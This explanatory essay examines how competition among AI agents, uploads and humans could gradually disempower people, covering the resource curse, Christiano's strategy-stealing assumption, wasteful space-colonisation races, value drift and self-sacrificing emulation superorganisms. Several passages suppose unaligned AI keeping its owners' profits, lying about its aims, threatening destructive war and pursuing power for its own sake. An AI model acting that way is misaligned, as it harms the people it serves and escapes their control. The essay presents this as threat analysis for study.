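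Leaders can also make bad bargains knowingly. A ruler might agree to stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI do as it pleases with his territory afterwards. Once some rulers had accepted such terms, those who refused would fall behind. Davidson sketches a version he finds more plausible, with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Each person gains on her neighbours by using AI systems that partly pursue worthless aims, although humanity as a whole loses ground. People come to believe whatever justifies their behaviour. Selection favours these beliefs even if nobody steals anything, because those who object start fewer companies and own less each year.

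He takes some comfort from the slow pace, which would give people time to understand the problem and respond. Jedlička goes further and thinks that Kulveit and his colleagues leave meaningful resistance out of their whole argument, describing only feedback that makes matters worse as society drifts towards catastrophe. Expectations alone can change what people do: a rumour that a bank is about to fail can make customers withdraw their money and cause the failure. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over could likewise produce mass movements long before any takeover. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", and thinks it could redirect or reverse the trend, or lead to serious conflict.

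People rarely accept a large loss of status quietly, as Jedlička says, but their resistance is most effective while institutions still need them. A strike hurts an employer who has no replacement workers, and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can bring down a government that has no other soldiers. Protest will have much less effect once agents can fill both roles. It may well come that late, because the changes *Gradual Disempowerment* describes are small and each is convenient at the time. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that short-sighted policy could contribute to disempowerment. People might therefore have both a clear warning and real bargaining power for only a short time.

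### Oil states and pensioners

Some governments already have little need for their citizens' work. Countries rich in natural resources tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties, a pattern economists and political scientists call the "resource curse". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's argument that automation could have the same effect on advanced economies, which they call the "intelligence curse". A government that earns its money from data centres, as others do from oil wells, would have less reason to educate its people or listen to them.

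*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. It applies the comparison to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, high-income countries where the state has long paid for schools, hospitals and many public jobs, but their citizens have little power over the government. The Gulf states are therefore better evidence that people can lose influence, or never gain it, and still live comfortably. Other oil states have fared differently, since Venezuela's people are poor while Norway is both rich and democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a great deal.

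The Gulf states also complicate the idea that influence comes from being useful, because citizenship counts for more there than economic contribution. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, migrants do most of the work and have almost no political rights, while citizens, who are much less necessary to the economy, receive most of the benefits. An automated country could treat all its human citizens as these states treat theirs, with AI agents in place of the migrants.

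But an oil state still needs people. Its rulers can afford to be generous, and they have good reason to fear a revolt if they aren't, because they depend on police officers and soldiers who have families among the citizens. A ruler whose police and soldiers were AI agents would have less to fear, so a fully automated state would probably treat people it didn't need worse than the Gulf states treat their citizens.

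Pensioners are the more hopeful comparison. Hundreds of millions of them receive an income without working, and very few workers propose to stop paying them. This is strong evidence that people can keep their property and income after they stop being economically useful, sometimes for thirty years. It also fits Hanson's picture of humans retiring among law-abiding robots.

But pensioners have protections that humanity as a whole might lack. They vote in large numbers, and the workers who support them, many of whom are their children, want the system to last until they retire themselves. An agent that never ages has no retirement to look forward to and no human parents. It might still pay pensions faithfully for centuries if its makers had built it to do so, or if human voters could replace it when it stopped. Today, a pensioner whose payments stop can complain to an official, sue the pension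 fund or move in with her daughter. If the official, the judge and her daughter's employer were all AI agents, her chances of getting help would depend on whose instructions they followed.

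## Whether human values can win when human labour cannot

The pensioner would be much better off if some of those agents worked for her. One could manage her savings and another could argue her case in court, even if she could do neither job well herself. Parents already rely on this kind of arrangement when they hire a security guard to protect their children at night. The guard does the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit. One person usually fills all three roles, because most people work at least partly for their own benefit, but the roles can be split. Human values could therefore still shape the future when human labour is worth almost nothing, as long as the agents doing the work do it for people.

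In such a world, agents would compete mainly with other agents. A family's agents might run a business, bargain with suppliers and guard against theft, then hand over the profits for the family to spend on a garden or a wedding. The family, like the investor in Davidson's argument, could stay competitive by letting its agents work without interference.

This assumes that the agents are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their owners intend. An agent with other goals might run the business very well but keep the profits. Alignment could also be expensive. A news company can easily train an agent to attract clicks, because clicks can be counted, but a rival that wants its readers to be well informed must first find a way to measure whether they are. The rival may pay more for an agent that does its job less well.

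Even if engineers could align agents without extra effort or any loss of capability, an owner's values could still be a handicap. An agent perfectly loyal to an honest owner won't commit fraud, even when fraud would be profitable. Engineers can't remove that handicap without changing what the owner wants.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Suppose a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competes with a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Both need energy, factories, allies and defences, so the utilitarian can do everything the paperclip maximizer does until the end, when it creates happy lives instead of paperclips. Until then, their different goals give neither an advantage.

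The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave this idea its usual form in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence is money, territory or power that its holders can later use for whatever they choose. "Stealing" a strategy here means copying it.

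Christiano imagines that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans the other 99 per cent. Drawing on an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor, he divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each of the 100 competitors should end up with 1 per cent of the total, so humans keep 99 per cent. In the earlier example about wealth, copying the AI would make the two growth rates equal, so the human share would never fall.

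The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow it too. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The proof works because both players can make the same moves and one player's win is the other's loss. Competition between humans and AI agents may lack one or both of these features. For example, an honest company can't copy a fraudulent one without ceasing to be honest, and a war can leave both sides with nothing.

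In the comments on Christiano's essay, the programmer Wei Dai argued that strategy-stealing was better treated as a goal than as an assumption. He also saw a conflict between obedience and winning. An agent that respects its owner's wishes has to defer to her even when she is wrong, while an unaligned rival can plan for its own goals without interference and exploit her mistakes. She also may not let her agent copy a strategy that is too subtle for her to understand.

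Christiano replied that he meant an agent that follows a broader wish, such as to make its owner money and keep her in control of the company, rather than one that carries out instructions like "start a car company". Dai objected that Christiano's earlier descriptions of safe agents involved much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday or fixing a bug without causing new ones. Christiano answered that by "preferences" he meant what people would want after reflection, which may differ from what they ask for. Serving those preferences makes the agent more competitive but also harder to check. An owner can tell whether she has an appointment on Tuesday, but she can't easily tell whether a ten-year plan she doesn't understand is the one she would have chosen after years of thought.

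People may also not want to compete for the distant future, because they get old and have children to feed now. Christiano accepts that those who care less about the long term will have less influence over it, but he thinks this gives unaligned AI only a one-time advantage and doesn't change how the competition works afterwards. Dai called this too glib, because a single loss could still deprive humanity of much of what the universe has to offer. Christiano shared some of this worry, particularly that people would give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

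### Races that everyone loses

Competition can also go badly when neither side has an advantage. In an arms race, two countries build more and more weapons because each fears the other's. If their arsenals stay equal, neither is safer than before, and both have less to spend on hospitals.

Suppose two countries each have 64 units of resources and compete for new territory worth 100. Each gets a share of the territory equal to its share of everything the two spend on the race. If a country's rival spends y, the amount that leaves the country with the most resources is

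√(100y) − y

When both follow this rule, each spends 25, wins half the territory, and ends up with 64 − 25 + 50 = 89. If they had agreed to spend nothing and divide the territory equally, each would have had 114. The race wastes half the territory's value. With n equal competitors, the wasted fraction is (n − 1)/n, so ten would waste 90 per cent.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) found a similar problem in the settlement of space. In his model, colonists launch probes, called seeds, towards stars and other places with useful resources. The first seed to arrive owns the place, since property rights are hard to enforce against something travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. The new colony grows for a while, then launches its own seeds.

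Suppose a colony can build a million seeds and one in a thousand survives the journey. It will have a thousand successors. But it could launch sooner or send its seeds faster, and accept fewer successors in return for an earlier arrival. Colonies that did this would pull ahead and claim the next stars. Their rivals would have to do the same, and the process would stop only when there was nothing left to trade for speed. At the leading edge, that happens when

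seeds launched ÷ seeds needed for one to survive = 1

Each colony then has one successor on average, and nearly everything it builds is lost on the way. Hanson's model also predicts that colonists will leave vast resources unused, because anyone who stays to develop them falls behind.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) doesn't claim that this will definitely happen. The result requires colonists whose values vary or can change, colonies that make their own decisions, and a wave of settlement that has travelled long enough for selection to determine who is at the front. He says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

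All the colonists would prefer to travel more slowly and waste less, so in principle they could agree to do so, but the agreement would be hard to enforce. In a March 1998 email to Dai, Hanson discussed "sooners", the American name for settlers who entered Oklahoma before the legal date. If everyone else was travelling slowly, some colonists could slip ahead, and the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. If those resources doubled with each year of lead, for example, catching someone ten years ahead would take about a thousand times as much as catching them at the start. Dai thought the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. An agreement would probably need to be in place, with its enforcers on board, before the first ships left.

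How much a race would waste also depends on how far settlers travel at a time. Hanson's colonists make many short trips, so selection acts over many generations. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an argument that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, says that such long-range settlement would take few generations and limited resources. But it adds that an earlier model by the same authors did not aim for maximum speed, and that competition might change how settlers behave.

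### Rivals that don't want an agreement

The utilitarian and the paperclip maximizer could negotiate an end to a wasteful race, because each wants to have resources left at the end. An agent with power-maximizing values, which treats growth and the use of resources as ends in themselves, would have no such reason to negotiate. It might burn an entire galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one. The paperclip maximizer would consider this a senseless waste of material for paperclips.

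The example is less strange than it sounds. Raising a probe's speed from 99 to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light makes it less than 1 per cent faster but takes about three and a half times as much energy. Over 10 billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of space, the faster probe arrives about 90 million years earlier, which is plenty of time to claim a galaxy. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent more than triples the energy again but saves only another 9 million years, so each further step towards the speed of light takes more energy and saves less time.

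Suppose a power-maximizer replaces one country in the race for territory and spends all 64 of its units to claim as much as possible.

| How the race goes | Ordinary country ends with | Rival ends with |
|---|---|---|
| They agree to spend nothing | 114 | 114 |
| Two ordinary countries spend 25 each | 89 | 89 |
| The power-maximizer spends 64 and the ordinary country 16 | 68 | 80 |
| Both spend 64 | 50 | 50 |

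The power-maximizer would have ended up with more if it had spent only 25 as well. But by spending everything, it gets 80 per cent of the new territory and begins the next race ahead of the ordinary country, 80 to 68. The ordinary country could copy this strategy and keep half of everything, but its half would then be worth 50 instead of 114. If the race went on long enough, a country could copy its rival's strategy perfectly and still have very little left to enjoy.

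Offering restraint to a power-maximizer doesn't help either. When two ordinary countries are in an arms race, one may reasonably cut its arsenal first and hope the other follows, but a power-maximizer would take advantage of the concession without making one in return.

Whether anyone would build such an agent matters a great deal, because the argument relies on the values that make bargaining hardest. Few people would set out to create a machine that burns galaxies for no further purpose, but less extreme versions could develop gradually, much as some people start saving for retirement and end up unable to spend the money. If firms keep whichever agents grow fastest, agents that value growth for its own sake may do slightly better than those that would rather stop and enjoy the results. That would push agents toward power-maximizing values, though not necessarily all the way, and an agent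 that still cared a little about something else would have a reason to negotiate.

### Other handicaps

**Moral constraints.** An honest agent is at a disadvantage when lying helps agents compete, as in Hendrycks's argument about looser rules. Good people may also refuse a strategy because it is bad in itself. If the most efficient economy depended on forced labour, a humane society would lose something by copying it even if it won. But people with bad values can have constraints too. A religious movement that wanted to persecute unbelievers might forbid its members to lie or charge interest, and those rules would hold it back just as they would a kind movement. Because reputation matters, moral constraints give ruthless agents an advantage only where people can't easily find out who is ruthless.

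**Threats.** Suppose humans and a rival AI can either fight or give in. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the war destroys everything. The humans value winning at 100, destruction at 0 and an AI victory at 50, because a world run by the AI would still contain some things they care about. Fighting is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 45 to them and giving in is worth 50, so they would rather give in. The AI values its own victory at 100 and everything else at 0, so fighting is worth 30 to it and giving in is worth nothing. The humans therefore know that the AI will fight.

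The humans lose because they care what happens to the world even if they don't control it. They can't make the same threat as the AI unless they stop caring, or at least convince the AI that they have. This favours bad values more often than good ones, but the advantage comes from indifference to disaster. A paperclip maximizer that expected a rival to make some paperclips would have the same handicap as the humans.

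**Fragile people.** An agent protecting humans has to keep them supplied with air, food and medicine, and an attacker can threaten all of these. A rival agent may have nothing similar to defend, so it could release a virus that kills people without putting itself at risk. In the worst case, people might have to live in sealed shelters, cut off even from messages in case some were designed to manipulate them. Their agents could keep competing, but the people would be giving up much of what they were competing for. The need to protect people is the clearest handicap that human values have and most possible machine values don't. This handicap would be smaller if the agents knew enough about people's wishes to carry on without them, or if people could survive in a sturdier form, such as uploads.

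**Simple goals.** Profit, territory and number of copies are easier to measure than a good childhood. It is easier to train agents to pursue a simple goal. It is also easier to write an institution's rules around one and to recruit allies, because everyone can see whether the goal is being met. This helps a company that cares only about profit, but also a campaign to eradicate a disease, since doctors can count cases. Complicated goals are at a disadvantage, and they include much of what people care about.

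Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others, and agents could exploit that on a very large scale. It isn't obvious whether this would help or hurt human values. Fear and flattery can be persuasive, but so can kindness, and an AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would have trouble winning sincere human supporters. It could lie about its aims, but its advantage would then come from dishonesty rather than the appeal of its values. Persuasion also matters less as humans lose influence, because there is less to gain from convincing them.

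Caution can be a disadvantage, because an agent that doesn't stop to ask whether its plan is a mistake will often move first. In a race to launch probes, for instance, a civilisation that spent a thousand years deciding what to do with the galaxies might find them already taken. Haste can help a well-meaning agent as much as a cruel one, though reckless agents sometimes destroy themselves. It puts people who are unsure what is good, and want time to think about it, at a disadvantage. Christiano's flexible influence was meant to let them postpone that decision, but they can do so only if they compete while they think.

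### Competing now and enjoying later

Agents that value hard work for its own sake seem likely to beat agents that would rather enjoy themselves. But an agent with enough foresight can work just as hard as its rivals, reinvest everything and put off enjoyment until the competition is over. If all agents could do this without any disadvantage, competition would stop favouring some values over others. Writers on the subject call this "decoupling", and they disagree about whether it would happen.

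The plan requires the race to end, because agents who postpone enjoyment until then gain nothing if it goes on forever. If there were endless unclaimed stars, an agent that paused to enjoy itself, or travelled even slightly more slowly than its rivals, would eventually lose nearly everything. But the universe is expanding, and galaxies beyond some billions of light-years are receding too fast for anyone to reach. Once colonists settle the last reachable galaxies, the race is over and they no longer have a reason to burn their resources on it.

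A probe could carry a plan for later happiness with almost no loss of speed. A probe that can build colonies already needs an enormous library of technical knowledge, and instructions to create good lives at the end might add a billionth to it. If these instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over a journey of 10 billion light-years. Bad luck, such as a collision with dust or a longer gap between stars, would matter far more.

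People on Earth are in a harder position because they can't put off eating, and a 70-year-old can't postpone a holiday for long. If they told their agents to reinvest everything, the people now alive would go without, and someone else would get the benefits.

The plan also requires the agent's values to stay the same while it waits. Copying errors needn't change them. If a computer keeps three copies of a file, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an error at any given place, and uses the majority version, the chance of a wrong result there falls to about three in a trillion. Living things have no method nearly as good. But agents competing over long periods would also design successors that think in new ways, and an instruction like "make people happy" might mean something different to a mind that understands the world in different terms. Checking that it still means the same thing takes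 time and money, which an agent that doesn't care what its successors value can save.

Suppose equal numbers of careful and careless agents are copying themselves. Each generation, the careful population grows by 4 per cent and loses 0.1 per cent of its copies to value drift, while the careless population grows by 5 per cent and loses 2 per cent. Copies whose values have drifted keep multiplying at the same rate as the population they came from.

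| | After 20 generations | After 200 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the careful founder's values | 44% | 11% |
| Hold the careless founder's values | 37% | 2% |
| Hold other values | 19% | 88% |

After 200 generations, the careless family is nearly seven times as large as the careful one. But the careless founder's values do even worse than the careful founder's, and most of the final population holds values that neither founder had. In this example, carelessness is a poor strategy for anyone who wants something in particular. It benefits only agents that are content to have powerful descendants of any kind, and those agents are already close to having power-maximizing values.

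The number of generations matters as much as the growth rates. Checking puts careful agents at little disadvantage if colonists reach the last galaxies in a few very long trips. But if they make thousands of short trips, or if agents redesign themselves every week before leaving Earth, the small advantage from skipping checks could decide the result.

People who expect decoupling reply that checking successors would soon take only a small share of an agent's resources. An agent that can take stars apart has more than enough energy to test a successor thoroughly. Even ten times the testing that seemed necessary would use little of that energy, and a successor that turned against its maker could destroy far more than the tests used. Most of the work might also need doing only once, because each later upgrade would be easier after an agent had worked out how to pass on its values.

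The sceptics answer that minds get harder to check as they get cleverer. A superintelligent agent could probably check a mind as simple as a human's in minutes, but it would need to check a successor at least as clever as itself. They also point out that many countries founded colonies that later broke away, some of which became more powerful than their founders, and that the most powerful societies today are not the ones that try hardest to make every citizen think alike. The comparison is suggestive, but governments have never been able to read their citizens' minds or copy them from a file, so their failures are weak evidence of what agents could do with those tools.

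If values keep drifting under competition, any plan to have AI agents gather resources for billions of years and then use them as people wanted in 2026 is less likely to work. A paperclip maximizer would face the same problem, because its descendants might stop valuing paperclips. The future would therefore be less likely to be devoted to a single fixed and worthless goal, but there would be no guarantee that it would contain much that people today would recognise as good.

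### Attack and defence in space

A power-maximizer's speed would matter much less if it could keep only the places it reached first. Stars are far apart, and an attacker has to carry its weapons across the gap, while a defender can draw on the energy and material of the whole system it occupies. If a settled galaxy needed only a small part of its resources to hold off an invasion, humane colonists could use the rest for good lives even with power-maximizers next door, though they would still lose the galaxies their rivals reached first. Assadi considered the same kind of defensive advantage for communities on Earth.

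Some people in this debate put the chance that defence would be easier than attack as high as 80 per cent, but these are guesses about weapons that don't exist. The objections are just as speculative. The most efficient way to collect a star's energy might be a huge, thin structure that couldn't dodge a fast projectile, so its owners would have to choose between efficiency and safety. An attacker that wanted only to expand could also put all its resources into weapons. Defenders would have to match at least part of that, which would bring back an arms race that a power-maximizer would have no reason to end.

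Philosophers disagree about how violent space would be even without such agents. Phil Torres has argued that settling space would have terrible consequences, and his picture of conflict there resembles Thomas Hobbes's war of all against all. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls that picture largely flawed. It accepts that any plan for space should account for the risk of creating vast suffering, but it also considers delay a serious danger because people could miss the chance to flourish there.

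Distance offers no protection against someone who can destroy more than they can conquer. Physicists have considered the possibility that empty space is not in its most stable state, and that a violent enough event could start a collapse that spreads at nearly the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. Nobody knows whether anyone could trigger this deliberately. If so, a small group with few resources could destroy galaxies that no army could capture, and humane colonists would have to watch every settlement within reach, including their friends'.

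## What competition could do to the individual person or mind

Even if the humane colonists survive and their agents stay loyal, the colonists may not be individuals in the way people are today. A mind could rent its arithmetic from one company and its judgement from another, or it could be one of a million copies. It would lose a different kind of individuality in each case.

Individuality can mean three things. Separateness is having a mind of one's own, with its own memories and decisions. Distinctiveness is being different from others. An evolutionary individual is a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole, so that selection can act on it. Identical twins have separate minds but may not be very distinctive. A honeybee colony is an evolutionary individual, because colonies differ, start new colonies and resemble the ones they came from, but it probably has no mind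 of its own. Competition could therefore destroy one kind of individuality and leave the others intact.

### Buying in the parts of a mind

In a scenario Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", minds give up their faculties one at a time. Some people become uploads and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate modules, the parts of a mind that do particular jobs, and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload can buy time on an arithmetic module instead of doing its own accounts. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words. Finally, it pays an executive module to scan its goals, run its personal life and manage its money.

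Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so they earn more. If every pair among 20 modules needs a custom connection, that makes 190 connections (20 × 19 ÷ 2). With a shared standard, each module needs only one, for a total of 20. An upload with an eccentric way of talking might have to replace its language faculty with a standard part because nobody else's modules could connect to it, even if others enjoyed its company. It would still be a separate mind, but a less distinctive one.

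Some uploads might keep their own faculties because they enjoy using them, as people grow vegetables or knit cardigans they could buy more cheaply. Bostrom expects more efficient uploads to outcompete these hobbyists. At first, the hobbyists would only shrink as a share of the population. But if competition pushed earnings down to the cost of running an upload, the hobbyists could no longer pay for their own computing and would lose what they had.

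Sotala argues that the modules for sale would probably be very good, because each could exploit the patterns in one kind of problem. Human vision does this when it recognises a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light. He describes a proposed "codic cortex" that would do something similar for software, letting a mind see at a glance that two very different-looking programs do the same thing. A programmer without one would have to work this out step by step, like a painter who had to look up every colour in a table of wavelengths.

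Bostrom allows that a mind might not divide easily into separate modules. An arithmetic module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit a particular executive module. The most efficient unit could then be a set of abilities about the size of a human mind. But he sees no strong reason to count on this. Human-type minds may be efficient only because brains can't copy their modules or send huge amounts of data to one another. Without those limits, there might be no niche left for minds built like ours.

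Economists have studied a similar puzzle about companies, and Bostrom cites Ronald Coase's 1937 work on it as background. If markets are efficient, why does a company employ its own accountants instead of hiring one whenever it needs some accounts? Coase's answer was that using a market has costs of its own, such as finding a supplier, agreeing a price and checking the work. A company keeps a job in-house when

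cost of doing it yourself < price of buying it + cost of arranging and checking the purchase

An upload could use the same rule. If it can do a sum for 3 cents and a module charges 1 cent, it should buy the sum as long as the arrangements cost less than 2 cents. Outsourcing might stop well before personal decisions, though, because they are much harder to describe and check than arithmetic. If an upload were deciding whom to marry, explaining everything that mattered to it might take as much work as deciding for itself. Bostrom's executive module avoids some of this explaining by reading its client's goals directly, but the client would still have to trust it to act on what it read.

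Someone who uses a calculator still has a mind of her own. Separateness is in more danger when the bought part makes the decisions, especially if copies of one executive module run millions of lives. (Bostrom's greater worry is that nobody conscious would be left, which would be a different loss.)

### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Uploads could also keep all their faculties but put a group's aims before their own survival. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that competition would favour superorganisms, which Shulman defines as groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

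The simplest advantage comes from avoiding fatigue. Suppose an upload sleeps for 8 hours a day, relaxes for 8, and works for 8 at an average of 60 per cent of its best. That equals 4.8 hours of peak work a day. Now suppose its operator saves a copy when it is most alert, runs that copy for an hour, deletes it and starts again from the saved version. The operator deletes 24 copies a day, and the same computer produces 24 hours of peak work, five times as much as before. If a job takes longer to learn, the operator can save a new version once the upload has learned it and run copies of that. An upload that cared about its own survival would try to escape this arrangement, but a member of a superorganism would accept it.

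Digital minds can test altered copies of themselves and delete the failures, which is easier when those copies don't object to being deleted. A superorganism could teach the same subject to a million copies in different ways and build the next generation from the best performers. Shulman expects most changes to the emulation software itself to leave copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help.

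Deletion would also keep members loyal. Copies start with the same values, but different experiences could slowly change them, so a superorganism would delete each copy before that happened. Its members could then trust each other without courts or contracts. For example, a group that had developed an unusually skilled worker could agree not to flood the market with copies of it, and keep charging a high price.

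Some people might agree to live like this. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might see deletion as no worse than forgetting last night's party. Others might accept death for a cause, as soldiers do. A superorganism needs very few volunteers, because it can copy them. If only one person in a million were suitable, there would still be about 8,000 candidates in the world.

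If wages had fallen to the cost of computing, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid other uploads for computing power, and the uploads that depended on wages could no longer afford to exist. A country could ban superorganisms, but it might fall behind a country that allowed them, particularly if economies doubled in size every few weeks.

Shulman also imagines two countries that could each destroy the other in a surprise attack, though retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. Attacking would be a disaster for people who value their own lives. A superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies, so it would see the loss as little different from an ordinary day's deletions and could make threats that no human government could match.

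Each copy in a superorganism might still be a separate mind for an hour, but it would hardly differ from the other copies. Selection would act mainly on the group, which passes on its saved versions much as an animal passes on its eggs or sperm, while the working copies are as disposable as skin cells. How much harm this would do depends on whether deleting a copy kills someone. If it does, deleting one every hour would cause 8,760 deaths a year on a single computer.

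The argument is about emulations, and parts of it apply less well to AI agents. An agent that never gets tired or bored gains nothing from starting each hour refreshed. Easy experiments and matching values would still be useful. The argument also requires very strong competition and a law that lets owners delete minds at will. Shulman calls his paper a very brief sketch, and he doesn't estimate how likely either condition is.

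### Minds that merge

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, consider artificially connecting two or more brains. A weak connection might only improve communication, while a strong one might merge the minds completely, which they compare to a split-brain operation in reverse. Surgeons perform split-brain operations to treat severe epilepsy, cutting the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain. In some experiments afterwards, a patient's left hand can pick out an object that the patient cannot name, because only the half of the brain without speech saw it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a patient has two minds, but if the operation can partly divide a mind, connecting two brains might partly join their minds.

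People might connect their minds through an exocortex, an implant that gradually takes over some of the brain's work. Implants in 2012 were several orders of magnitude too crude for this. Connecting would be much easier for uploads, which are already software. A 2009 mailing-list post, *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, argues that competition would push them to connect. Brains are efficient partly because their parts share information very quickly, so a society whose members shared thoughts directly would have an advantage over one whose members had to talk.

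Sharing everything also has disadvantages. Suppose three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is right about 78 per cent of the time. If they merge, they share every mistake, and the merged mind has to be right about 78 per cent of the time to match the vote. An efficient society might therefore keep some of its minds apart. Merging also doesn't have to make minds more alike. A poet and an engineer who merged would lose their separateness, but the result might be more distinctive than either.

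### Whether humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual

People and AI might also become a single unit while each person kept her own mind. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg raised this possibility in a September 2025 essay in PNAS, whose opening is reproduced in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025). They compare it to earlier transitions in which independent units became parts of larger ones, as when genes joined into chromosomes, cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* explains that cooperation isn't enough for such a transition, because selection must also begin to act mainly on the whole and the parts must lose the ability to reproduce independently.

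Rainey and Hochberg's main comparison is with the complex cells that make up animals and plants. In the usual account, two microbes began to live together, and one became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. It lost most of its genes, and the cell's nucleus now controls it. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a human version in which people would provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the information hub. The institute calls the idea speculative.

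The origin of our cells was probably more complicated than a single event between two partners. Researchers at IRB Barcelona and a partner institute spent more than five years comparing families of genes with tens of thousands of bacterial, archaeal and viral genomes. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A Spanish study published in Nature reimagines the origin of our cells* thinks the results challenge the two-partner idea. A partnership between humans and AI would also have more than two members, since companies own most of the AI.

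Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, uses an experiment on bacteria to explain how two partners could start to evolve as one before either depends on the other. His laboratory put two strains into 60 small wells. The strains were identical except that one glowed green and the other red, so an equal mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours, the researchers kept 30 of the communities and started two new ones from each, using samples of about 100 cells.

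When the researchers chose communities at random, the green strain, which grew slightly faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the yellowest communities, both strains survived, although neither had evolved to cooperate. The rule for choosing communities was enough to make selection act on the mixture, but only while somebody enforced it. Rainey expects that if the rule lasted long enough, the strains would evolve ways of staying together without it.

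A similar rule could bind people to AI. If the law required everyone to carry an AI device and copy its contents onto a new device for each child, children would inherit their parents' AI along with their genes, and selection could favour some partnerships between people and AI over others. Rainey thinks AI differs from other tools that parents pass on, such as hammers, because it learns from its user and responds at once.

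Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets out three routes. ("Autogenic" means that the new partner comes from within the lineage, as AI comes from humans.)

- **AI that doesn't reproduce.** Developers keep retraining a system that influences how people live and who has children. Rainey thinks current language models broadly fit this description. Selection on humans may change, but human–AI pairs don't reproduce as pairs, so they are not evolutionary individuals.
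- **AI that reproduces independently.** AI systems evolve as lineages of their own and then form partnerships with humans. Because the partners' interests could conflict, each would need some way of choosing good partners or punishing bad ones.
- **AI that children inherit.** Families pass their AI systems on, as in the example of the device. Rainey considers this the clearest case in which a tool could become part of a new individual.

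In 2023 he called transitions of this kind "imminently realizable". The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that the newer paper doesn't predict one and only explains how to recognise it. Most of the conditions are not met today:

| Condition | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human–AI pairs differ | Yes. People use different systems, and some systems adapt to their users. |
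| The differences affect how many children people have | Perhaps slightly. AI influences who meets whom and who gets which job, but its effect on family size is unclear. |
| Children inherit the partnership | Rarely. Some get a parent's phone, apps or subscriptions, but many start with a system that millions of others use. |
| Neither partner reproduces without the other | No. People can have children without AI, and companies make new AI systems. |

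Even a law like the one in Rainey's example would work slowly, since a human variant with a 10 per cent advantage takes about 2,300 years to become common. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a device that parents handed down after 25 years might keep their records and preferences but would be very unlikely to run the same AI. People could become dependent on AI much faster, but through habit rather than selection between families.

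Companies could evolve faster than families. Today they compete but rarely produce new companies that resemble them. Rainey suggests that AI could change this if a company stored its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in a system that could start new companies and recruit people to work in them. Restaurant chains already do something similar with manuals, but less accurately. The market would then favour whichever combination of AI and staff was copied most successfully, and such companies would tend to hire and keep people who followed the AI's directions. As long as investors decided which companies to copy, however, this would still be artificial selection, as in animal breeding.

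Rainey warns that humans, like mitochondria, could become necessary but subordinate, and that having invented AI would not protect them from this. Mitochondria survive in nearly every complex cell, but they have lost their independence. But Hochberg says such a change would not necessarily be threatening, because past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life.

Both views assume that the larger unit would still need people. Cells kept their mitochondria because they needed the energy. But mature AI agents could run power stations and build data centres without human help, and competition might then favour companies with no people. A lasting partnership is more likely while AI still has important weaknesses, or if people insist on keeping control of how AI is copied.

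Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a reply to Rainey and Hochberg, that even a true evolutionary individual might not have a single mind. He describes five levels of integration, from using AI as a tool to sharing a system of thought with it. At the top level, a person and an AI would jointly maintain memories of events, use them in many kinds of thinking and correct each other's versions. A navigation app remains outside a person's mind even if she can't find her way without it. Shi thinks that people commonly use AI to support their thinking and that stable routines are emerging in which each side responds to the other, but nobody has shown that the top level exists.

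### Whether competition would preserve variety

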